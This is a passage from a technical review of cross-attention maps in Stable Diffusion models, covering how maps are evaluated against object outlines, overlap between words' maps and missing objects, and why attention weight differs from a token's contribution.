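Yi and colleagues plotted each step's score as a fraction of the score at the last step, so the curve is evidence of when the maps settle but not of how accurate they are. If the score were 0.18 after ten steps and 0.20 at the end, the plotted value would be 0.9, even though the map's edges would match the picture's poorly at both points. Low scores would be unsurprising, because the picture's edges include those of every object, while a good map for "bird" should contain only the bird's.

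Oh and Park (2026), in *Attention Frequency Modulation*, found a similar development without looking at outlines or single words. At each image position, they averaged the eight highest token weights to measure how concentrated the attention was there. They then separated the grid of averages into broad and fine patterns with a Fourier transform, which describes a grid as a sum of waves of different lengths. The share of fine patterns grew over 50 steps, most steadily in the half of the UNet that shrinks the image representation. The tennis picture shows that those layers aren't necessarily the best for locating objects.

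A head's relevance to a concept hardly changes from step to step. Park and colleagues calculated separate relevance vectors for each of the 50 steps, and these grouped by concept rather than by step. Someone who selects heads for "animals" can probably use the same ones at every step.

Which steps to include depends on what the map is for. Maps from late steps fit the finished picture well, but the prompt has little effect by then. Yi and colleagues removed it for the last 20 of 50 steps with almost no change to the picture. Early maps are vague, but the prompt matters most in those steps. FA-Seg, which only locates things, takes its maps from the last step, while Cao and colleagues, who want to change the layout, work on the first 25 of 50 steps.

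It is therefore a little surprising that early steps improved DAAM's masks. One possible reason is that the late maps concentrate on details. If the late maps for "cat" are brightest on the face, a mask made from them alone may miss much of the body, because the threshold is a fraction of the highest value. Adding the broader maps from earlier steps would raise the values on the body and bring more of it into the mask.

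### Following a map through the run

A map summed over steps can't show when a word's attention reached its final place. Two words might have similar sums even if one word's attention was on its object from the start and the other's moved there halfway through the run. In *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, Xiao and Legrady (2026) built a tool to show such differences. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 30 steps on 60 prompts with 16 seeds each. They combined the layers and heads as in DAAM but kept a separate map for every step.

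The tool plots two measures over time. The first is entropy, which shows how widely a map is spread. After dividing the map by its total, so that the values p add up to 1, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log p

On a 64 × 64 grid, an even map has an entropy of about 8.3. If the attention is spread evenly over only a tenth of the grid, the entropy falls to about 6.0. Entropy stays the same when a bright patch moves from the left side to the right, so the second measure compares each map with the one from the next step and rises when attention moves.

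In Xiao and Legrady's example, a prompt for a bird on a branch, attention was broad at first and changed a lot from one step to the next. The changes became smaller in the middle of the run and very small towards the end, which agrees with what Yi and colleagues found. Xiao and Legrady's tool also lets users check a curve against the maps, so someone who sees a jump at step 8 can look at the maps from that step and see what moved. It can show the maps of two words side by side, along with maps of their overlap and their difference.

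The timeline has four named phases, from "early exploration" to "detail refinement". Xiao and Legrady fixed the number four in advance to make the display easier to read, so the phases aren't evidence that generation has four natural stages. Some of the displayed maps are averages over all 16 seeds. An apple can appear in different places with different seeds, so an averaged map shows where the apple tends to be and may not match any single image.

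In a pilot study, eight people rated the tool's timeline and phase display as useful, with median scores of at least 4 out of 5. The study didn't test whether the tool led them to correct conclusions about the model. Xiao and Legrady warn that users may take the maps as proof of what caused the picture, and their instructions described the displays as summaries of attention.

### Recording the choices

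A caption such as "attention map for *zebra*" fits thousands of different maps. To reproduce one of them, a reader needs the settings of the run as well as the choices made afterwards. Tang and colleagues give the model version, picture size, number of steps, guidance scale and sampler for their images. The seed and the exact prompt are also necessary for a single picture. A complete record for one map could look like this:

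```
model         Stable Diffusion 1.4, 512 × 512 pixels
run           50 steps, DDIM sampler, guidance 7.5, seed 12
prompt        "photo of a zebra"
token         "zebra", position 4, from the run with the prompt
layers        all five 16 × 16 layers
heads         all eight in each layer
steps         1 to 25, counted from the noisy end
combination   mean over layers, heads and steps, equal weights
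enlargement   bicubic, negative values set to 0
colour scale  0 to the map's own maximum, 0.031
threshold     none
```

The same step number can refer to different points in a run because papers count in different directions. Yi and colleagues count down from 50, so their step 40 comes early in the run, while Oh and Park count up. A step's position also depends on the total number of steps, since step 10 is a third of the way through a 30-step run but a fifth of the way through a 50-step run.

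Describing selected heads as "the 30 most relevant" is too vague, because the ranking depends on the list of concepts and words used. Giving each head's layer and number identifies them exactly. It also helps to explain how the heads and steps were selected, because someone who tries many combinations of 128 heads and 50 steps can probably find one that highlights almost any object they hoped to see. Choosing the heads and steps before looking at the picture guards against this, as does printing the map from all heads and steps next to the selected one.

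## Testing whether a map matches where the object appears

Measuring how well a map locates a zebra takes an outline of the zebra that doesn't come from the attention layers. The usual test has five steps:

1. Generate a picture and record the word's map.
2. Outline the object in the finished picture, by hand or with a separate program. This gives the true mask.
3. Turn the map into a mask with a threshold.
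4. Compute the IoU of the two masks.
5. Average the IoU over many words and pictures.

With τ = 0.4, the 4 × 4 word map from the earlier example gave a mask of five cells. Suppose the object really fills the five cells on the right.

```
mask from the map     true mask
0  0  1  1            0  0  1  0
0  0  1  1            0  0  1  1
0  0  1  0            0  0  1  1
0  0  0  0            0  0  0  0
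```

The masks share four cells and together cover six, so the IoU is 4/6, or 67 on the 0-to-100 scale most papers use. With τ = 0.3, the mask grows to nine cells and contains the whole object, but the IoU falls to 5/9, or 56. With τ = 0.6, the mask shrinks to four cells, all inside the object, and the IoU rises to 4/5, or 80. Someone who tries many thresholds and reports the best score can therefore get a much higher result from the same map.

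A mask that marks the whole image would score 5/16, or about 31%, which is the object's share of the picture. This score is a useful minimum for a map to beat.

Small objects are harder to score well on. If a mask extends 8 pixels too far on every side, which is the width of one cell in the finest layers, the IoU is 91 for a square object 320 pixels wide but 64 for one 64 pixels wide.

### DAAM on generated pictures

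Tang and colleagues ran this test on 200 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0. They used 100 COCO captions as ordinary prompts and made 100 unusual ones by randomly swapping nouns among captions. For each countable noun in a prompt, two annotators outlined the object by hand if it appeared in the picture.

The table shows the mean IoU for DAAM at τ = 0.4 and for some of the comparison methods. "COCO classes" are the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels.

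| Method | Ordinary prompts, COCO classes | Ordinary prompts, all nouns | Swapped nouns, COCO classes | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole image | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| STEGO | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| DAAM | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| CLIPSeg | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
| Mask2Former | 84.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 |

Mask2Former learned from hand-outlined photographs of the 80 COCO classes. It does best on those classes and fails on most other nouns. CLIPSeg also learned from outlines, but it accepts any word as input, so it is the fairest comparison for DAAM. DAAM does well for a method that was not trained to outline objects. On all nouns in ordinary prompts, it scores 11 points below CLIPSeg and 7 points above STEGO, which divides pictures into regions without having learned from outlines.

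The swapped nouns test whether the maps depend on familiar scenes. If the map for "dog" were bright wherever dogs usually appear in photographs, it should score much lower when the dog appears somewhere unusual. The score fell by only 4.0 points for COCO classes and 2.4 for all nouns, so the maps seem to follow the object in the generated image. With 100 prompts in each set, part of that drop could be chance.

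Marking the whole image is an easy baseline to beat, though, and Tang and colleagues don't include two harder ones. The first is the map for "dog" from a run with another seed, which would show how much of the score comes from objects tending to be near the centre. The second is the map of a different word from the same prompt. According to *D-Fusion*, the maps of words that don't name things are usually bright around related objects. If the map for "a" in "a dog" scored 50, a score of 65 for "dog" would be much weaker evidence about the word "dog".

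### Asking people about the other words

Outlines only work for words that name visible things. To outline "running", someone would first have to decide whether it covers only the legs or also the swinging arms, so Tang and colleagues asked people to judge the maps directly.

"What the DAAM: Interpreting Stable Diffusion Using Cross Attention" sampled 200 words from each of the 14 most common parts of speech in COCO captions and generated a picture and a map for each of the 2,800 word and prompt pairs. Three raters per pair saw the picture, the heat map and the prompt with the word in red. They rated how well the highlighting reflected the word on a five-point scale from "bad" to "excellent", or answered that the word was too abstract or the picture too poor to rate.

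Tang and colleagues dropped any pair that one or more raters had called too abstract, and took the median rating for the rest. Six parts of speech had enough ratings left. Maps for nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives were rated close to "good" or slightly above, and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair".

The raters never saw a map paired with the wrong word, so it's hard to know how strict they were. Given a picture of one running dog, they might well rate the map for "dog" as a decent map for "running". Including some mismatched maps would have tested how strict they were.

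Tang and colleagues concede that the map for "quickly" could also explain "running", and they say that they wanted to demonstrate plausibility rather than compare quality. The raters could judge whether an explanation was plausible, meaning that it looks right to a person, but not whether it was faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computed. Tang and colleagues are less careful in their conclusion, where they write that the outlines and the ratings "prove the correctness of our attribution method".

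### DAAM on real photographs

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, tested DAAM on photographs instead of generated pictures. They built a dataset called COCO-IT, with 6,927 combinations of a COCO photograph, a caption and an object that the caption mentions. They added noise to each photograph, had Stable Diffusion 2.1 remove it with the caption as the prompt, and recorded the maps during this process. They then compared the maps with COCO's outlines of the objects.

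DAAM scored between 34.5 and 35.4, depending on the number of steps, while marking the whole image scored 14.9. Kong and colleagues' own measure, based on conditional mutual information, scored slightly lower than DAAM. They used one threshold for all photographs, chosen to give the highest score on those same photographs, so about 35 is the best DAAM could do in this set-up.

DAAM scored 37.9 with a single step and noise too faint for a person to see. This was higher than its scores with 50, 100 or 200 steps.

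### Why scores from different tests can't be ranked

DAAM has scored about 75, 65 and 35 in three tests. The 75 comes from Park and colleagues, who used 100 pictures of single animals. It would be wrong to conclude that DAAM works twice as well on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model they used, as on version 2.1. Several other things differed between the tests:

- **Size and number of objects.** A prompt like "photo of a zebra" tends to give one large animal. COCO photographs often contain several things, and the objects in COCO-IT covered only about 15% of the picture on average, going by the whole-image score.
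- **Origin of the picture.** Park and colleagues and Tang and colleagues recorded the maps while the model was drawing the object. Kong and colleagues recorded them on photographs that the model had no part in making.
- **Source of the true masks.** Park and colleagues used Grounded-SAM, a program that makes its own mistakes. People make different ones, and they have to decide whether a zebra's mask includes the grass in front of its legs.
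- **Threshold.** Kong and colleagues picked the best threshold afterwards, while the others reported three fixed ones.

The choice of pictures alone can greatly change the score. When Meng and colleagues tested their full segmentation method with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on five sets of photographs, it scored 60.7 on Pascal VOC but only 16.1 on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. They also show a crowded scene in which every model they tried missed a small person.

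Meng and colleagues' score also isn't quite the same measure as DAAM's. They average over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one, while Tang and colleagues average DAAM's score over individual masks. In Meng and colleagues' test, the words also compete for each pixel, whereas DAAM makes a separate mask for each word. To tell which of two methods is better, we need scores for the same pictures and masks, calculated by the same rule.

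### What newer segmentation methods add

Some newer methods that build on UNet attention score above 60 on Pascal VOC, but much of that score comes from steps applied after the word map is made. *SeeDiff* (2025) reports that the 16 × 16 maps highlight only a few parts of an object and lack sharp edges, so it uses their brightest points as seeds from which to build a mask.

*FA-Seg* starts from a similarly coarse map, which takes 70% of its weight from the 16 × 16 layers and none from the 64 × 64 layers. It then multiplies this map by the self-attention weights, which measure how closely image positions resemble each other. Each position's new value is an average of the old values at similar positions. A bright patch on a cat's face can therefore spread over the rest of the cat but tends to stop at the lawn, because grass positions mostly resemble other grass positions.

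FA-Seg scored 64.0 on Pascal VOC with this refinement and 39.6 without it. The cross-attention map supplies the object's name and rough position, but the outline comes largely from similarities between parts of the picture, so the 64.0 does not measure how well a word map alone fits an object.

FA-Seg also uses other models to list the objects that are probably in a photograph, and Meng and colleagues use GPT-4o for this. With the correct list instead, FA-Seg's score rose from 64.0 to 69.7 on Pascal VOC, which has 20 classes, and from 31.3 to 45.1 on Pascal Context, which has 59.

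### Words for things that aren't there

The list matters because a word's map doesn't reliably show whether the object is in the image. DAAM's mask always contains at least one point, since the highest value in a map passes any threshold. Tang and colleagues' test couldn't detect this problem because it included only objects that had appeared.

In FA-Seg's examples, words for objects that are not in the photograph still produce maps with bright areas. Meng and colleagues point out that scaling each map from 0 to 1 can then cause pixels to be labeled as an absent object instead of one that is present. They filter out absent objects beforehand and call this a drawback of their method.

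*D-Fusion* seems to show the opposite. When the model failed to draw a cat the prompt asked for, the map for "cat" had no clearly highlighted area. These observations may be compatible, because a weak, blurry map can look empty on one colour scale and bright on another. Measuring how often the maps show that an object is missing would require a test on many pictures with missing objects, using unscaled values.

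### Matching pictures with captions

Some evidence suggests that the strength of the attention, apart from its location, reflects whether a caption fits a picture. *Towards Multimodal Understanding via Stable Diffusion as a Task-Aware Feature Extractor* reports a test of this with Stable Diffusion 2.1. For each pair of picture and caption, the method adds noise to the picture at five levels, sums the cross-attention maps over layers and noise levels, and pools them into one number. The pooling raises e to the power of each value, adds up the results and takes the logarithm, so the highest values count most. The method then chooses the caption with the higher number as the better match.

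The first benchmark, MMVP-VLM, consists of pairs of pictures that differ visibly, for example in which way an animal is facing, but that CLIP gives nearly the same vector. The pooled maps scored 34.6%, compared with 29.6% for the OpenCLIP model whose text encoder Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses. This suggests that the UNet's image features capture something that OpenCLIP's picture encoder misses. But the benchmark has only 135 pairs, so the lead is about seven pairs. The best CLIP-style model in the comparison, DFN, scored 39.3%.

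Winoground, the second benchmark, is harder. Each item has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. The pooled maps got all the matches in an item right 10.5% of the time and OpenCLIP 8.4%, both below the 16.7% expected from random scores. On the easier task of choosing the right caption for each of the two pictures, the pooled maps scored 31.9% and OpenCLIP 30.7%, against 25% for guessing.

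The maps therefore contain some information about whether a description fits, but little about who is doing what to whom. A bright map for "dog" and another for "cat" would fit "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" about equally well. The test also can't show whether a bright patch is in the right place, because pooling discards position.

### From localization to grounding

People often take a high IoU as evidence that the model has grounded a word, meaning that it has tied the word to a particular part of the picture and drawn that part because of the word. They reason that because the map for "zebra" overlaps the zebra, the image positions there match the key for "zebra", and therefore the word put the zebra there.

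If a word's map fits an object well across many pictures, the UNet's features at those positions must contain something that the word's key can pick out. This is enough for finding the object's rough position or choosing a region to edit.

A map that matches the object's location doesn't show that the word caused the object to appear there. The attention weight between an image position and a word depends on the position's query as well as the word's key, and the query is computed from what the position already represents. A position that represents part of a zebra can therefore give "zebra" a high weight even if something else caused the zebra to appear there.

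Kong and colleagues' photographs are a clear example, because the captions played no part in creating the objects in them. The maps still located the objects much better than marking the whole image did, and they were most accurate when there was almost no noise and the model had almost nothing left to draw. The same could happen in a generated picture. Once the early steps have produced a rough zebra, its positions may match the word "zebra" in all the later steps, even if an end token was mainly responsible for producing the animal.

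*BiasMap* (2025) uses a method called OVAM that can make a map for a word that was never in the prompt. OVAM compares the new word's keys with the image queries, much as in the scoring of heads by concept, and adds up the resulting weights as DAAM does. If someone generates a picture from "a man riding a bicycle", OVAM can produce a map for "wheel". That map might fit the wheels very well, even though the word "wheel" had no causal influence on the picture because the model never received it.

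A map can also highlight the wrong object because of a neighbouring word. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) gave Stable Diffusion 2 existing pictures of a carrot and an eggplant. With the prompt "an orange carrot and another object", the DAAM map for "carrot" highlighted the carrot. When they changed "orange" to "purple", the map for "carrot" highlighted the eggplant instead. Attention also followed the colour in pictures of unnaturally coloured fruit and vegetables.

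This is probably because "purple" comes before "carrot", so CLIP's text encoder can mix the colour into the vector for "carrot". The map then shows where the picture matches something like "purple carrot", and the eggplant may be the closest match. An IoU test would count this as a failure to locate the carrot, although the map correctly shows which positions match the vector.

A low score doesn't rule out causal influence either, because a word can affect parts of the picture outside the object it names. Kong and colleagues point out that a vapour trail can help identify an airplane. If the word "airplane" led the model to draw both the plane and its trail, a faithful map of the word's influence would include both. That map would lose points for including the trail if it were scored against an outline of the plane alone.

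*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) describes the same problem for heat maps that explain image classifiers. Annotators can outline an object but not the evidence that a model used, which may lie elsewhere in the picture. A heat map can therefore be well localized without being faithful, and vice versa.

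## Reading the overlap between the maps of different words

People also compare the maps of two words by measuring how much they overlap, which is easy and doesn't require an outline of either object. But the result depends on the size of the masks, and even the maps of unrelated words overlap a lot. So if the maps for "giraffe" and "zebra" are bright in the same place, that is not enough to show that the model has confused the two animals.

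### Measuring overlap

Thresholding two maps gives two masks, which can then be compared by IoU. Here are two invented masks for the prompt "a man riding a bicycle":

```
"man"          "riding"
0  1  1  0     0  0  1  0
0  1  1  0     0  1  1  1
0  0  0  0     1  1  1  1
0  0  0  0     0  0  0  0
```

The masks share three cells and together cover nine, so the IoU is 33 on the 0-to-100 scale. IoU doesn't show whether one mask lies mostly inside the other, so Tang and colleagues also compute the percentage of each mask that lies inside the other. Three of the four "man" cells are in the "riding" mask (75%), but only three of the eight "riding" cells are in the "man" mask (38%), so in their terms "riding" dominates "man".

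The same three cells are the numerator of both shares, so the ratio between the shares is the ratio of the mask sizes. Whenever two masks overlap, the larger one dominates, so a word may count as dominant only because its map is flatter.

Some measures don't need a threshold. Marioriyad, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem*, scale each map so that its values add up to 1. With p and q for the two words' values at a position, one of their measures is

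overlap = Σ pq / (p + q)

Maps with no position in common score 0 and identical maps score 0.5, so these scores aren't comparable with the IoU of two masks. Another of their measures is the distance between the centres of the two maps, which can mislead when one thing surrounds another. A cat in the middle of a lawn has nearly the same centre as the lawn, even if the maps for "cat" and "grass" hardly overlap.

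### Words linked by grammar

Tang and colleagues measured overlap in pictures generated from 1,000 COCO captions. A program parsed each caption to find which words depend on which, for example that "man" is the subject of "riding". They kept the ten most common kinds of link, which gave about 8,000 pairs of words, and compared the DAAM masks of the two words in each pair. The table shows some of the averages.

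| Word A | Word B | Share of A inside B | Share of B inside A | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any word | an unrelated word | 65.1 | 66.1 | 47.5 |
| subject | its verb | 76.4 | 63.9 | 52.2 |
| object | its verb | 75.6 | 46.3 | 55.4 |
| adjective | its noun | 62.4 | 77.6 | 51.1 |
| "oranges" | "pile", in "pile of oranges" | 73.5 | 57.9 | 47.5 |
| noun | a noun joined to it by "and" | 58.0 | 56.1 | 38.2 |
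| word | another word for the same thing | 84.8 | 77.4 | 66.6 |

Unrelated words have a mean IoU of 47.5, higher than the average of 43.4 for all the linked pairs, so an IoU of 45 between two words does not show that they are linked.

Chance alone would give much less overlap. Two independently placed masks that each cover 30% of a picture would share 9% of it and together cover 51%, for an IoU of about 18. One likely reason for the higher figure is that many pictures have a main object that is bright in most words' maps. Another is that the maps of all the words brighten together wherever the start token gets slightly less weight.

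Maps of words for the same thing overlap most. Maps of nouns joined by "and" overlap less than those of unrelated words, probably because the nouns often name separate objects. The overlap of 38 for these nouns is weak evidence that the model mixes the objects' features, because it is below Tang and colleagues' own baseline for unrelated words. They nonetheless consider it high and suspect mixing.

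A verb's map tends to contain the maps of its subject and object. Tang and colleagues suggest that the verb provides context for the subject and object and their surroundings. The pattern seems to hold whichever way the grammatical link runs. In "a man riding a bicycle", the parser treats "riding" as a modifier of "man", and in links of this kind 79% of the noun's mask lies inside the modifier's mask.

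However, at least one of the figures for objects must be wrong. The mean IoU of 55.4 is higher than the 46.3 next to it. A pair's IoU can never be higher than either share, because the two masks together cover at least as much as each one does.

Adjective masks tend to extend beyond the masks of the nouns they modify. This surprised Tang and colleagues, who expected the mask for "rusty" to lie inside the mask for "shovel". Going by the two shares, the adjective masks are roughly a quarter larger than the noun masks. The difference could mean that adjectives affect the background, or just that their attention is spread more evenly.

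### Changing only the adjective

Tang and colleagues followed this up by generating a picture from "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then replacing "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden". To keep the layout the same, they reused the cross-attention weights from the original prompt in every version, a technique from Hertz and colleagues.

The shed changed along with the shovel, turning grey when the shovel was "metallic" and wooden when it was "wooden". In a second prompt, a "bumpy" ball rolled down rugged ground, a "smooth" ball down flatter ground and a "spiky" ball through blades of grass. Changing the colour of a car also tinted the street behind it.

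This is much better evidence of causal influence than the overlap figures, because only the adjective changed. The attention weights were fixed, so the new adjective can't have changed the background by drawing attention to different places. It must have changed the values that the layers passed to the image.

The adjective's own map may not show how "wooden" reached the background. Changing the adjective also changes the vectors for "shovel", "shed" and the end tokens, so any of these could have carried "wooden" there. A run that replaces only the vector at the adjective's position would test this.

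The evidence also comes from only three hand-picked prompts. Tang and colleagues note that one could measure how much green a "green" car adds to the street, but they don't report doing so. They add that the effect isn't always a fault, since a rusty shovel may well belong in a rusty shed.

### A giraffe and a zebra

Tang and colleagues also tested whether similar objects are harder to draw together. They used WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, to find COCO objects of the same kind, such as two wild animals or two vehicles. They wrote 1,000 prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra", about half with similar objects and half with dissimilar ones, such as "a cake and a bus". Three people looked at each picture and marked which objects they saw.

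Both objects appeared in 52% of the pictures for pairs of similar nouns and 61% for other pairs. Prompts for a giraffe and a zebra often produced only one of the animals. The mean IoU of the two nouns' masks was 46.7 for similar pairs and 22.9 for other pairs.

Pictures with less overlap were also more likely to show both objects. When the IoU was at most 40, both appeared in 72 to 78% of pictures, depending on whether the objects were similar. When it was at least 60, both appeared in only 10 to 36%. Pictures that failed to show both objects had more overlap even among pairs of the same type, so the similarity of the objects doesn't explain the whole relationship.

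The 46.7 is much higher than the 22.9, but about the same as the 47.5 for unrelated words in ordinary captions. Interpreting an overlap score therefore requires a comparison with similar prompts, as well as an idea of what the scene should look like. *CoBind* (2026), a method that adjusts attention during generation, doesn't push apart the maps for "person" and "hat" in "person wearing a hat", because some overlap is correct there.

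### Does overlap cause the failure?

Marioriyad and colleagues call overlap the root cause of missing objects. In their account, if the maps for "cat" and "vase" cover the same region, the word with the stronger attention there dominates and the other word's object never forms.

Researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 190 prompts that each named two objects, and used a question-answering model to check which objects appeared in the images. They compared success with three properties of the maps: the average strength of the attention, how far it spread, and how much the two objects' maps overlapped. All three correlated with success, overlap most strongly.

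The words are unlikely to compete in the softmax itself, because the start token gets most of the weight. If the weight of "vase" at a position doubles from 0.02 to 0.04 while the other tokens' scores stay the same, the other weights shrink from a total of 0.98 to 0.96, so "cat" loses only about 2% of its weight. If the words do compete, it is more likely because the layer adds both words' values to the same position, blending cat and vase there.

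The correlation would also appear if the failure caused the overlap. Suppose the model draws only a giraffe. The giraffe may well be the best match for "zebra", so both words' masks cover it and overlap heavily. The masks in the giraffe and zebra experiment add up attention from all the denoising steps, most of which come after the layout has formed.

Attention can follow a picture in this way. When Fathi and colleagues used the prompt "purple carrot", the map for "carrot" moved to an eggplant that was already in the picture.

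Some failures don't produce overlap, though. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes a picture with a cat but no frog, in which the map for "frog" highlights irrelevant regions. *CoCoNO* (2024) describes a prompt for a cow and a buffalo that produced a single animal, with the maps for the two words highlighting different parts of it. IoU could be low in both cases.

The overlap and the failure may also share a cause, such as the starting noise. Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, found that when a prompt named four objects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew all of them in only 27% of pictures. Yet for 80% of such prompts, at least one of 11 seeds gave a complete picture. An unlucky seed could lead to both overlapping maps and a missing object.

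Wu and Summa's results in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix* (2026) suggest that some failures begin in the text vectors, before there are any maps. They developed a score for how poorly a simple combination of the vectors for "blue", "pizza" and the rest of the prompt predicts the vector for the whole prompt. The score predicted which pictures would have the wrong attribute with an AUC of 0.89 (the chance that it ranks a random failure above a random success, which is 0.5 for guessing). The study covers colours and materials, not missing objects.

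### Looking at the early steps

If overlap causes failures, it should be present before the picture has settled. The best test would run the same prompt with many seeds, to keep the similarity of the words constant, and check whether high overlap in the first few steps predicts a missing object in the final image.

Several related studies measured properties of the maps other than overlap. In *Delta-K*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared prompt objects that appeared in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, which doesn't use a UNet, with those that were missing. Words for missing objects had weaker and patchier attention from the start. Attention statistics from the second step predicted which objects would be missing with an AUC of about 0.78.

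In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict the quality of the finished picture from early attention maps. It worked well on several models, including the UNet-based Stable Diffusion XL, and scattered early maps often preceded failures. At least some of the difference is therefore present early, and isn't a late reaction to a missing object. But the results suggest that weak or scattered attention comes first, rather than overlap. Cao and colleagues similarly hypothesize that scatter within one word's map is a main cause of overlap between words.

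An image can fail to match its prompt even when every word has a strong map in the early steps. *A-STAR* (2023) shows a run for a prompt with a dog, a beach and an umbrella in which all three words had strong maps in the first three steps, but not all of them stayed strong to the end. Its example of overlap, between "bear" and "turtle", uses maps averaged over all the steps, so it can't show when the overlap began.

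Even an early warning that an object will be missing might come from the forming picture rather than the attention maps. Betti and colleagues trained a network to predict missing objects from the attention map, the object's name and a forecast of the finished picture. At step 25 of 50, it detected 77.0% of missing objects with all three inputs and 74.8% without the attention maps. The maps added little, as one would expect if they mostly reflect a picture that is already forming. At step 5, the network detected about 50% of missing objects, but Betti and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison without attention maps, which would show whether early maps contain information that the forecast lacks.

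Early overlap could predict the failure without causing it, since a bad seed could produce both. Testing whether overlap is a cause requires an intervention. Marioriyad and colleagues reduced overlap during the first 25 of 50 steps, and the share of pictures with both objects rose from 40% to 88%. This is the best evidence that overlap matters, but their method reduces overlap by changing the latent, which also changes the unfinished picture. Moving the picture towards two separate objects would separate the maps even if overlap had no effect of its own. In the same test, Attend-and-Excite reached 77% by strengthening the most neglected word, without targeting overlap directly.

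None of these studies ran a cleaner experiment, which would edit only the attention weights and leave the latent unchanged. The experiment would use seeds that produce both animals and force the early maps for "giraffe" and "zebra" to overlap, while keeping each word's total weight the same. If one animal then disappeared much more often than after an equally large edit that didn't add overlap, that would show that overlap is a cause.

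The layers where overlap best reveals a problem may not be the ones where changing attention fixes it. Wu and Summa measured how much of an adjective's attention fell on the brightest region of its object's map, and compared common combinations with rare ones. On average, the overlap was lower for rare combinations, most of all in the deepest layers of the UNet's downsampling path. But strengthening the adjective's attention improved the colour most in layers of the upsampling path. The improvements were small, and Wu and Summa didn't establish that the layers differ significantly.

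## Why attention weight is not the same as a token's contribution

Attention maps show the weights in M, but a cross-attention layer adds MV to the image features, so a token's contribution also depends on its value vector. A token with a low weight can contribute more than one with a high weight if its value vector is much longer.

### Weight times value

At one image position in one head, the output is

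output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

where aⱼ is the weight on token j, and vⱼ is its value vector after the layer's last learned matrix has projected it into the image features. Token j's contribution is aⱼvⱼ. Here is an invented example for a position on a bicycle, with only three tokens:

| Token | Weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 0.92 | 0.1 | 0.092 |
| "bicycle" | 0.03 | 3 | 0.09 |
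| end token | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 |

The start token gets 18 times as much attention weight as the end token, but the end token makes the largest contribution, more than twice the start token's. "Bicycle" contributes almost as much as the start token with only a thirtieth of its weight.

The lengths of the vectors don't show their directions. If the contributions of "bicycle" and the start token pointed in opposite directions, they would nearly cancel.

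Within a single head, the map for one word still shows where that word contributes more or less. The token has one value vector in that head, which is the same at every image position and denoising step because the text vectors never change. Multiplying the head's map for "bicycle" by the vector's length therefore scales every cell by the same factor and leaves the pattern unchanged. This doesn't hold when comparing two words or adding up several heads, because the value vectors differ between words and between heads.

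Suppose one attention head gives "bicycle" a weight of 0.04 on the left wheel and 0.01 on the right, and the word's value vector in that head has length 1. A second head gives it weights of 0.01 on the left and 0.03 on the right, with a value vector of length 5. The weights add up to 0.05 on the left and 0.04 on the right, so a summed map is brighter on the left. But the word's contribution also depends on the value vectors. If they point the same way, multiplying each weight by the vector's length gives a total contribution of 0.09 on the left and 0.16 on the right. DAAM adds up weights over 128 heads, so a head whose value vector for "bicycle" is close to zero can still affect the map.

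### Most of the weight, none of the content

The start token is the extreme case. Yi and colleagues averaged the attention weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 over image positions and prompts, and the start token received more than 0.9 of the weight at every step. Its vector is the same for every prompt, so it can't carry information about the prompt. They checked this by filling all 77 positions with the start token's vector, and the pictures showed nothing from the prompt. When they used one start token followed by 76 end tokens, the pictures showed the prompt's content again.

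A little algebra shows what the start token does with all that weight. The weights at a position sum to 1, so the start token's weight is 1 minus all the others. With v₀ for its value vector, the output becomes

output = v₀ + Σⱼ aⱼ(vⱼ − v₀)

where the sum now leaves out the start token. The first term is a fixed background, the same at every position and for every prompt. The start token's weight determines how far the other tokens can move the output away from this background. Yi and colleagues likewise conclude that the start token mainly adjusts the weights on the other tokens.

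This may explain why masking the start token was so damaging in Yu and colleagues' test, even though the token has no content. Removing it from the softmax in the bicycle example raises the weight on "bicycle" from 0.03 to 0.375 and the weight on the end token from 0.05 to 0.625. Both contributions grow more than twelvefold, a change the rest of the network was not trained to handle.

Language models also tend to put a lot of attention on their first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The sink's location varies among image models. Li, Yang and colleagues studied two diffusion models without a UNet, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026). The first position was the strongest sink in fewer than 1% of heads. Attention collected instead at certain text positions, near the boundary between text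 and image tokens, and in corners of the picture. Disturbing some of these positions had little effect on the models' scores, so Li and colleagues also distinguish where attention accumulates from what the image depends on.

### Words against end tokens

Yi and colleagues produced the picture of a chair from the words "A blue bird" by exchanging the end tokens of two prompts. They describe 3,000 pairs of prompts (their introduction mentions 1,000), of which 2,000 followed a template, as in "a brown chair", and the rest were longer sentences. They measured how well each picture matched the prompt that supplied its words and the prompt that supplied its end tokens.

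One of their measures was CLIPScore, the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the text. It averaged 0.276 for the prompt that supplied the end tokens and 0.236 for the prompt that supplied the words. Another was BLIP-VQA, which asks a question-answering model questions such as "a blue bird?" about the picture and records the probability of a yes. Its scores were 0.444 and 0.333, respectively. The end tokens' prompt scored higher on both measures, but many pictures must have kept something from the words.

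In a second experiment, they kept each prompt's own vectors but replaced those for either the words or the end tokens with zeros. A zero vector has a zero key, which still receives a share of the attention, and a zero value, which adds nothing to the image.

| Vectors kept, besides the start token | CLIPScore | BLIP-VQA | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| words and end tokens | 0.311 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
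| end tokens only | 0.300 | 0.747 | 0.889 |
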